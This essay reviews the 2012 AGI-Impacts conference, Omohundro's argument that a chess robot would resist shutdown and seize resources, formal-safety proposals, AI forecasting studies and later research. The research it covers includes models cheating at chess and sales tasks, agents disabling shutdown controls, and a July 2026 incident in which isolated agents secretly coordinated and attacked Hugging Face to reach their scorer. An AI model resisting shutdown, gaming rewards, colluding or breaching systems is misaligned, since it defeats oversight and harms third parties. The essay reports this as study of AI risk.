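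Hibbard was also close to the sponsor, the Singularity Institute. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the prize and introduced him as one of four new research associates. According to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page*, he became an associate during AGI-12 but had written the paper before then. A public dialogue with the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had partly inspired it, and it built on one of the institute's own papers, according to the same notice. Neither announcement names the judges or the other candidates.

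This doesn't necessarily mean the institute rewarded a friend. AGI-12's reviewers had accepted the paper separately, and few other papers at that conference could have competed for a prize about safety. According to his log, Hibbard had also criticized the institute's ideas in 2003 and 2005. But the prize is better evidence of what the institute valued than of what the AGI researchers valued.

### Schneier on trust

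AGI-Impacts had two keynote speakers. Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could become dangerous, and his talk became the first paper in the special issue. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert from outside both the philosophy of AI and AGI research, presented the theory of his new book, *Liars and Outliers*.

Schneier began from the fact that people depend on strangers all the time. In *The Big Idea*, a short essay about the book, he gives airline pilots, hotel clerks and cash machines as examples. Trusting them, in his sense, means expecting them to act predictably, and it requires no affection or closeness. But wherever people cooperate, somebody can benefit by abusing the arrangement. Schneier calls these people parasites or defectors, and he asks how a society keeps them from wrecking the systems they live off.

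Schneier (2012), in *Trust, Security, and Society*, names four kinds of pressure that induce people to cooperate: moral, reputational, institutional, and security systems. A shopper may decide not to steal because she thinks it is wrong, because she worries about what her neighbours would say, because the law deters her, or because the shop has fixed an alarm tag to the goods. Locks, tags and encryption provide only the last kind of pressure. Schneier therefore told the conference that security needed to mature into a wider discipline concerned with establishing and maintaining trust. He added that many actors, including agents of the state, undermine that trust.

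Müller's summary of the talk does not mention AGI. The theory fits the conference in one respect, because the organisers had asked for AI that is predictable as well as safe, and Schneier uses "trust" to mean predictability. It is harder to see how all four pressures would act on a superintelligence. Reputation works on people who need the goodwill of others, and the law works on people whom the state can punish, but a machine with no serious rivals might not need goodwill and might be impossible to punish. Its builders would then have to rely on whatever morality they had managed to give it and on security systems that it might be clever enough to defeat. Most of the issue's papers on safety are in effect about either morality or security systems.

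### From 39 submissions to nine papers

The organisers received 39 submissions by the deadline and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. AGI-12 accepted 34 of 80 (about 43%), according to its publisher, Springer. AGI-Impacts was more selective on these figures, but its call asked only for short abstracts, which are quicker to write than the full papers in the AGI-12 proceedings.

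Of the 11 accepted papers and two keynotes, nine "made a timely submission" for the journal issue, in Müller's words, and passed a further review, which he did himself with the help of plagiarism software. If the first reviewers saw only abstracts, he may have been the only person to referee the full versions. The book from Thessaloniki had a stricter procedure, with reviewers at both stages.

Omohundro's is the only keynote among the nine. The eight contributed papers are:

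- two on predicting AI, one by Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh and the other by Ted Goertzel
- five on making AGI safe or ethical, by Miles Brundage, Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Alexey Potapov with Sergey Rodionov, and András Kornai
- one by Sandberg on the ethics of brain emulation

Conference organisers wrote or co-wrote two of the eight contributed papers in the issue. Another two came from people who also had papers in the AGI-12 proceedings, one by Ben Goertzel and one by Potapov and Rodionov. AGI researchers therefore wrote only a quarter of the contributed papers, although they made up most of the audience in December.

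Three accepted papers did not appear in the issue. Two were probably the papers Sandberg had advertised by Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and the economist Robin Hanson. Shulman's was called "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?" Robin Hanson (2012), in *Em Econ, London Style*, posted his slides and a recording next to those from a London talk on the economics of brain emulations, or "ems", so his Oxford talk was probably on the same subject. The third paper has not been identified, and it is not known whether Shulman and Hanson missed the deadline, failed Müller's review or chose not to submit.

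Counting Sandberg's paper, probably three of the 11 accepted talks were about brain emulation, and only his was published. Someone who knows the conference only from the special issue would underestimate how much of it was about copying human brains rather than designing machines from scratch.

The forum post *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* (2013) lists the first five videos that FHI released, which show the talks by Armstrong, Brundage, Omohundro, Sandberg and Shulman. When a reader asked about the rest, FHI replied that it would add more, but probably only the best recordings. Adam Ford, who filmed the event, also interviewed several speakers, including Schneier in *Privacy, Security, & the Future* (2013).

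The loss of Hanson's paper also affected the balance of the issue. The joint announcement of the two conferences, the Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact*, had advertised discussion of "risks, benefits and societal impacts", and the call had more questions about impact than about safety. But Müller found that risk took precedence in the submissions, so he left the word "impacts" out of the issue's title. Authors seem to have had more to say about what might go wrong than about how AGI would affect wages or government. A paper on the economics of emulations would have been one of the few to cover such effects, but the printed issue has no such paper.

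The issue came out in June 2014, eighteen months after the conference, and Müller gave no reason for the delay. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute had expected it in 2013. In April 2013 *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013), from Kornai's research institute in Budapest, SZTAKI, still described his paper as about to appear. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was in press when the issue came out, and Müller referred readers to it for more work on the subject. The journal later corrected errors in the editorial.

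## Why might a machine with a harmless goal do harm?

In his keynote at AGI-Impacts, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used a chess robot as his example of a dangerous machine because its goal seems innocent. He predicted in his abstract, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012), that such a robot would protect itself, acquire resources and improve itself even if nobody had built those tendencies into it.

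In the preprint of the resulting paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) went beyond Bostrom's account of instrumental goals by also explaining why people would build such machines and how they might build safe ones. He published much of the text as blog posts, including *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) and *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013).

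### Why people would build them

In 2013 most machines did only what they were programmed to do, and a person stepped in when a situation called for something new. Relying on a person slows the response, which is a disadvantage against fast competitors. Financial traders compete over milliseconds, and a missile defence system that waits for a human decision may fire too late. Omohundro cited a 2010 US Air Force report predicting that humans would be the weakest component in many systems by 2030. Autonomous software is also cheap to copy, so the owner of a program that earns money by itself has a reason to run many copies. Omohundro expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so".

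He then argued that designers would make these systems approximately rational, in the economist's sense of maximising expected utility. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The system therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of firing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rocket has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, which is less than the $100,000 cost of firing. Firing would be worthwhile if the chance were 20%, because the expected damage would then be $200,000.

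Omohundro expected the designers of important systems to build machines that maximise a utility function as well as they can, because economists have linked consistent choice to maximising expected utility. Real machines can only approximate this, since in his formal version the number of computing steps grows roughly as N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ, where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible observations and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each, that is 10²¹ steps. He argued that sufficiently powerful approximate systems would still have the same harmful tendencies, and that weaker ones would try to gain resources until they could act on those tendencies.

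This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Consistent choices fit some utility function, but that function could be very complicated and include a great deal of concern for people. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as optimising goals. Müller had a similar worry when he edited the paper, and wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence might have no goals at all, and that classical critics such as Dreyfus and Searle had given reasons to doubt that AI would develop full agency.

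### What the chess robot would do

Omohundro grouped the resulting tendencies, which he called drives, into four kinds.

*Self-protection* comes first. A chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so preventing people from unplugging it becomes a subgoal. This undercuts the assurance roboticists often give nervous visitors that they can always unplug the machine. If a roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It would also have reasons to back up its data, spread copies of itself over several places, and protect its utility function. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist because the change would make it play less chess.

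*Resource acquisition* follows because the robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It could get these by trade, but also by breaking into computers and robbing banks. *Efficiency* means getting more chess out of the same resources. Improving a search algorithm uses resources once but helps for as long as the robot runs, so the earlier the robot finds the improvement, the better. In *self-improvement*, the robot goes further and redesigns itself, removing whatever irrationality it finds. Omohundro compared the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

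A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the first drive arises. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins from now on, and it would win 1,000 more if left running. A technician is about to unplug it for good, and resisting has a 10% chance of success.

expected utility of allowing shutdown = 0

expected utility of resisting = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100

The robot resists, and it would do so even if the chance of success were one in a million, because allowing shutdown scores nothing. Small changes to the case can reverse the result:

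| Change to the case | Allow shutdown | Resist | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | Resist |
| The technician will restart the robot, at a cost of 10 wins, but will scrap it if it resists and fails | 990 | 100 | Allow |
| The utility function subtracts 500 for resisting | 0 | 100 − 500 = −400 | Allow |
| Same penalty, but resisting works 90% of the time | 0 | 900 − 500 = 400 | Resist |

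The argument depends mainly on the assumption that nothing except winning counts. Omohundro himself noted that the robot's utility function gives no negative weight to murder. The last row shows that adding a penalty is an unreliable fix, because the penalty has to outweigh whatever the machine could gain by resisting, and that gain rises as the machine gets better at resisting.

The calculation also assumes that the robot knows about plugs and technicians. The argument therefore applies only to machines with a narrow goal and a broad understanding of the world, the combination that Müller and Cannon doubted.

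In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning and explain it to friends. He had expected audiences to accept the problem and start discussing safe designs, but some people stood up at his lectures and shouted. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the standard AI textbook now includes the example of a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and takes over extra computing power, as a logical consequence of making winning its "sole objective".

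### Would it really rob a bank?

Thorstad accepts that power and money would help with many goals, but thinks much less follows from this than people suppose. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would actually seek power, and would seek so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish this.

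Omohundro stipulated that his robot has no goal except chess, so the objection doesn't refute his example. But it raises the question of whether anyone would build a capable machine with such a narrow goal. Omohundro had allowed for other goals by defining drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and he recommended building machines with cooperative goals. He and Thorstad mainly disagree about how hard it is to build such machines.

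Thorstad thinks language models make the problem look easier. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would consider doing this if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a capable system need not follow instructions so literally that it kills people. But the model was only answering a question, and in 2026 AI agents wrote that an action was wrong and then took it anyway.

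### Building safe machines in stages

Omohundro based his remedy, the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", on how stone arches were built. A half-built arch falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch was complete and stable. Similarly, engineers would begin with very limited AI systems that they had proved safe, use them to design somewhat less limited successors and prove those safe too, and then repeat the process. The early systems would also help people model human values and forms of government, which the later ones would need to respect.

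The first systems would have to meet constraints that an engineer can state exactly. Omohundro proposed that they should:

- run only on specified hardware and use only specified resources
- reliably shut down under specified conditions
- improve themselves only in ways that keep these constraints in place

A system that cannot gain resources can do little to act on its drives, whatever its utility function is. But he did not want to rely on constraints alone, because a machine with a reason to break out would look for situations that its designers had failed to foresee. He thought they should also give it a utility function that favours staying within the limits. He did not think this was enough without a proof, because the machine might understand the limits differently from its designers.

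Omohundro acknowledged that the strategy restrains only the people who follow it. Once designs for powerful systems are widely available, anyone could turn a safe one into a harmful one by changing its utility function. Harmful systems have no safety limits, so he thought safe ones would need more resources to keep up. He compared harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to stop early and very hard to stop late. Early detection might require pervasive surveillance. He hoped that intelligent systems could limit this surveillance to precisely defined dangerous behaviour and keep everything else private, but he did not explain how.

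### What a proof can guarantee

A formal proof of safety starts from a mathematical model of a computer and its program, and a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. The proof shows that the program meets the specification in every case the model allows. This is an advantage over testing, which can only sample some of those cases, and engineers have used such methods in safety-critical systems.

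But the proof is about a model of the machine, and the real machine may differ from it. Omohundro gave the example of two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same physical one. Researchers had shown that one could extract a secret key from the other by observing side effects in their shared hardware. A proof that the two machines exchange no messages could be valid and still miss this. He also cited Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, who described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The source code could then be provably correct while the running program was not. Omohundro proposed proving every layer correct, starting with a proof checker short enough for people to check by hand.

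Physical systems are harder still, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. He thought the best anyone could hope for with them was a strict limit on the probability of something going wrong.

The specification can also be wrong. An engineer might correctly prove that the chess robot always picks the move with the highest expected number of wins, but the robot would be as dangerous as before. "Uses only this hardware" is easy to state formally, but nobody knows how to formally state "does no harm". The later stages of the scaffolding would need something like it.

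Omohundro later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and others, which addresses this objection more directly. It calls for a model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. The model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. People can also inspect and criticise the model and the specification separately from the AI, which should be easier than inspecting a large neural network. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they still have to be right, and a model of how an entire society would respond to a superintelligence is far beyond anything engineers have verified so far.

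### Language models that cheat

By 2025 developers had built capable AI agents, mostly by training large language models on text, then using reinforcement learning to reward successful answers and actions, instead of writing the utility functions Omohundro had expected. This makes his prediction harder to test, because harmful behaviour could have two sources. A model might work out that a harmful action would help with its task, as the chess robot does, or it might repeat behaviour that was rewarded in training.

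In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues ran an experiment very close to his example. They told reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to win at chess, and some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the opponent. This shows that a model told to win may use means nobody intended. But tampering with a game is a shortcut to the goal, and falls short of resisting shutdown or acquiring resources.

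Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, regarded the chess setting as a toy and built eight others. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota by logging an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. Every model they tested cheated in most of the settings. Across four pairs of models compared before and after reasoning training, the training increased the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Since these models had practised on coding and mathematics problems, the pattern suggests learned habits, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had practised similar cheats or had generalised from reasoning that involved no cheating.

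Other research looked directly for the behaviour that Omohundro described. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked an open model, OLMo-3, during reinforcement learning. The rate of instrumental behaviour, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, rose from 25.0% to 46.1% early in training and then fell to 11.8%. In preliminary results for a larger version, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that cheating rose by 32% in an OLMo-3 model of the same size. The two teams used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that cheating and power-seeking can move in opposite directions.

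In ordinary work, such behaviour seems to be uncommon. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports power-seeking in 1.82% of system administration tasks, before correction for errors by the AI judge. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the shortcut was to disable the controls that would shut down a training run. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%) across the seven tasks. The researchers also cautioned that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the resistance to shutdown found in earlier experiments.

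When the researchers blocked the official route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, use of the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the models were choosing means to an end. But two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of all cases. If the behaviour followed simply from having a goal, as Omohundro argued, it should be spread more evenly across capable models. Such large differences suggest that training matters a great deal.

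### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case occurred outside any experiment on the subject, in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the ability of AI agents to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The isolation failed much as it did in Omohundro's example of the virtual machines, because the agents ran separately but shared a service where they could leave messages.

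On the surface, Omohundro's prediction came true. Agents with a narrow task broke into other people's computers because they expected this to help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used AI systems to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the program that scored their work, or access to it, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

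The resemblance does not extend to self-protection. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task, or ended their own run, to get information for the others. A few reasoned that they had little to lose because their chances were already close to zero. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by helping, and Omohundro had expected even a machine with many copies to keep preserving itself.

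Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI did, in its technical report on the incident. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the models involved, and that some of it had earned rewards. In one case an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied it and received full credit. Agents also probed off-limits infrastructure more often. They had learned to set up improvised message channels, probably because OpenAI had trained them to work together using an official tool, and this may explain why they were willing to make sacrifices for one another.

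The evidence therefore favours learned habits over the pure form of Omohundro's mechanism, in which the drives follow from the goal alone. But the agents also made plans, divided up the work and chose targets that they thought would be useful. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents turned to forbidden methods mostly where the permitted ones did not work, as the models in *Instrumental Choices* did when the official route was blocked. It seems likely that training made them willing to break the rules, and that means-end reasoning led them to Hugging Face.

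In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software from its products could reduce the rate of such attacks by a factor of more than 100. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something that operates until it is counteracted, and the remedy was far simpler than a formal proof. But it doesn't guarantee that no agent will attack. The evaluation had involved tens of thousands of agents, so even at a very low rate, a few could still do so.

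## How well could anyone predict AI, and what did the participants expect?

Warnings that AI will be dangerous and claims that it will never arrive are both predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) asked how people reach such predictions and when they deserve belief. The paper directly follows Omohundro's in the special issue, and his claim about drives is one of the five cases on which it tested its methods. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to organise the conference, so they were partly examining the basis of their own field.

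### Taking a prediction apart

Armstrong and colleagues counted as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove false. They distinguished four types:

- dates and outcomes, such as the claim that a machine would pass the Turing test (pass as human in written conversation) by 2000
- scenarios, or claims about what would follow from some event, such as mass unemployment if someone built a human-level AI that was cheap to copy
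- plans, or claims that a method would work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan
- claims about the whole field or a whole approach, such as that AI is impossible or that most AI designs would develop dangerous drives

A prediction can be based on a causal model, as when a physicist works out where a planet will be. People who don't know the causes can still extend a trend, such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They can also take the "outside view", which means expecting a case to go the way others in its class went. Other predictions rest on philosophical argument, expert judgement or non-expert judgement. Most predictions about AI combine several of these methods, though the people making them often don't say so.

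The first step is to find something testable. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence that it cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas thought people could see that such a sentence was true, and concluded that no machine could match a human mind. His argument places no limit on what a machine might do in practice. Armstrong and colleagues drew a weaker, testable claim from the intuition behind it: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". They then found a hidden assumption in the argument, that a running computer program resembles a perfect reasoner that knows everything its axioms imply. A real program may be more like a person, who makes mistakes and still functions.

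They proposed testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the trend would still have held. Robin Hanson had used the dates of earlier transformations, such as the arrival of farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. But the ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal, and either change would have made the dates quite different. Moore's law is more robust, since it is hard to imagine how a surviving technological civilisation could have missed it, unless it lacked a free market. The test is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the claim that Greece could have industrialised is itself a judgement.

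### When an expert deserves trust

Research on expertise suggests that how well experts perform depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well at repeated tasks that they can split into parts, especially if they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasting the date of human-level AI is a unique task, and forecasters get no feedback because nobody has built the machine. Armstrong and colleagues went through a list of the features that help experts and found that only one clearly applied to forecasts of AI dates, which was that people expect errors.

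An expert can improve their odds of being right by breaking the question down, or by building a simple model and trusting it over their own hunches. When experts disagree, outsiders have no reliable way to pick the right one. A good record and a willingness to make clear predictions are encouraging but weak signs that an expert is right.

The paper also separates "grind" from "insight". Grind is hard work that people can be confident will succeed, such as making chips faster, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The paper's example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to prove since the nineteenth century. If building AI also requires insight, forecasts of its date need much wider margins of error.

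A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Hardly anyone in 2014 could have named that date, which supports the point that insight is hard to predict. But the example also blurs the distinction between insight and grind, because modern AI systems owe much of their ability to more computing power and data, which is mostly grind.

### Five famous predictions

In 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. They expected significant progress on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement. Armstrong and colleagues thought this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. The four included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They had divided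 the problem sensibly and knew many of the difficulties. They were also used to solving problems that looked similar, and seem to have assumed they would solve this one too. Rochester's computer had only 73,728 bits of memory, so they were also assuming that most of what a brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. The work took many decades longer than they had hoped.

Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI* in 1965. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. Armstrong and colleagues found these predictions remarkably accurate, and often right for the right reasons. But Dreyfus went too far when he said that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. By 2014 a computer had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which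 uses puns and indirect clues, and language models have since provided much stronger evidence against his claim.

Every sign the paper recommends would have led a reader in 1965 to trust the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and the reader would have been wrong. Armstrong and colleagues admitted this and concluded that their tools give only weak evidence about who is right. They mostly advised everyone to be less certain.

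Searle's argument imagines a man in a room who follows written rules for answering in Chinese without understanding a word. It sets no limit on what a machine can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions around it. Two were that philosophical work on understanding might help AI designers, and that programs built from symbols with suggestive labels such as "red" and "block" would fail. They judged both correct because the field had moved away from such programs. That is good evidence for the second prediction but weak evidence for the first, since the field could have moved on without help from philosophy.

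The third prediction was that, other things being equal, a team building a machine from brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than a team using ordinary computers. They thought it was too early to judge. It now looks doubtful, because the most capable systems run on digital chips, although their neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain. Searle might have rejected the prediction, since it depends on the extra assumption that a machine with understanding can imitate understanding more easily than a machine without it.

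Armstrong and colleagues could check the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions against results. They split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, working in random order and accepting anything that had come true by 2011. They marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%. Armstrong and colleagues considered the combined 42% for true and weakly true impressive for such specific claims. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues trusted his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, more than his judgement, because they thought someone who marks himself so generously is not learning from his mistakes. They rejected his broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", which also covers biological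 evolution, because a meteor could have changed all the dates.

"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" accepts as nearly certain that an AI could develop the drives Omohundro described, but argues that the claim that it very likely would needs further assumptions. Many people turn down power and money, so not every intelligent agent behaves as he predicted. The paper also questions whether a machine would turn itself into a strict maximiser of expected utility. In theory, an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money repeatedly to anyone who exploits them, but people have such preferences and are rarely ruined by them. A machine might also avoid becoming a strict maximiser because it could then sacrifice something it valued but had failed to write down. The paper recommends using Omohundro's theory as economists use supply and demand curves, as a simplified picture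 from which designers explain how their own system differs.

They took critics' failure to answer the warnings as some further support for them. Critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger, sometimes from the audience at conferences, and people defending the warnings could always point out a flaw. This is fairly weak evidence, because the defenders themselves judged who had won these arguments.

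In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller described the five predictions as poor, especially the optimistic ones. That fits Dartmouth, but Kurzweil was an optimist and did better than expected. Five predictions chosen for their fame can't show how often optimists are wrong in general, so Armstrong and colleagues turned to a larger collection to examine that.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

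In a search for MIRI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found 257 AI predictions published from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these in 2012, and the journal paper repeats their main findings. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after Armstrong and Sotala excluded those beyond 2100. Over a third of forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts.

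The last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently mistaken another column for a list of experts. That column marked predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's bare intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts, and its counts matched theirs, at 62 and 33. Some people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

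Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also cleaned the collection. It removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI, leaving 65 predictions. Armstrong reanalysed the data with people sorted by occupation, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates for the predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
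|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So the groups did differ, although the medians come from small groups (13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the others). After the correction, the predictions are still widely scattered. The result about death also holds, since a forecaster's age had almost no correlation with how long they expected AI to take. Every group except the outsiders still tended to say "10 to 25 years".

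Armstrong and colleagues had also noted that forecasts already proved wrong looked much like those still open, which might suggest that forecasters had learned nothing. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this comparison is misleading because a 100-year forecast cannot fail for a century, so the failures in any collection are mostly short forecasts. If the failed forecasts resemble the whole collection, later forecasters must have made fewer long ones.

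In *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts argued that AGI researchers' forecasts would be too early, perhaps by decades, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to join the field and to announce their views. This was a sensible inference, but by late 2026 the AGI researchers' median forecast of 2033 looked closer to the truth than their more cautious colleagues' median of 2051.

### Ted Goertzel's forecast

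In the next paper in the issue, the sociologist Ted Goertzel predicted where progress in AI would come from, rather than when AGI would arrive. He acknowledged that most progress so far had come from narrow AI, but argued that the field would depend increasingly on "strong AI" for at least the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years. He used the term to mean software with more general abilities that could act independently in complex environments, whereas Searle had used it to mean a program with a real mind.

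He based this on a comparison of six areas of applied AI, including heart pacemakers and socialist economic planning. According to the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, he expected narrow and strong approaches to merge as programmers moved from tools to agents. He thought the time was right because computing power and the supply of data had grown greatly over 25 years and people understood intelligence better. Six cases chosen by the researcher are a weak basis for a forecast about a whole field, and by the standards of Armstrong and colleagues, the forecast relied heavily on his judgement.

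It has nevertheless held up well. By 2026 general-purpose models could write software, answer medical questions and work as agents, and programmers often adapted one of these models instead of building a separate tool for each job. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, continued to succeed, but much of the progress came from general ones. He was also right about computing power and data.

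He was less right if "strong AI" meant the methods of the AGI community. Its members had worked on cognitive architectures and on theories such as AIXI, while the successful models came mainly from training large neural networks. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set out to build general AI, which was also the community's goal.

### The Müller–Bostrom poll

While these papers were on their way to print, Müller and Bostrom asked the participants themselves what they expected. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an online questionnaire that they sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

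- participants in the 2011 PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki
- participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts in Oxford
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search

They avoided terms such as "AGI", "singularity" and "human-level", which might have annoyed some people or linked the poll with a particular camp. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They later regretted the vague wording "most human professions", which could mean most existing professions or the professions in which most people work. Müller's editorial describes the same poll as about machines that surpass human ability in nearly all respects, which is a much more demanding standard.

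Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then named the year by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist, or ticked "never". These are the medians, the dates with half of the answers on either side:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
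| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In their report on the poll, Müller and Bostrom counted 111 participants across the two Oxford conferences, only seven of whom had come just for AGI-Impacts. Müller's editorial, however, gives about 150 for AGI-12 alone.

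The groups agreed surprisingly well about the 50% date, given that Müller and Bostrom described the Thessaloniki participants as often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. Only the AGI participants' date differed noticeably from the others, and by no more than ten years. They also supplied 42% of the replies, which helps to explain why the overall median is the same as theirs. Giving each group equal weight would move the date closer to 2050. Either way, the experts put the 50% date roughly 27 to 37 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom mentioned the old habit of predicting AI in about 25 years before giving their results.

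Despite this agreement, individual answers varied widely. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because people could answer as late as the year 5000 but no earlier than 2012. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the figures, which makes the dates look too early, especially those for a 90% chance.

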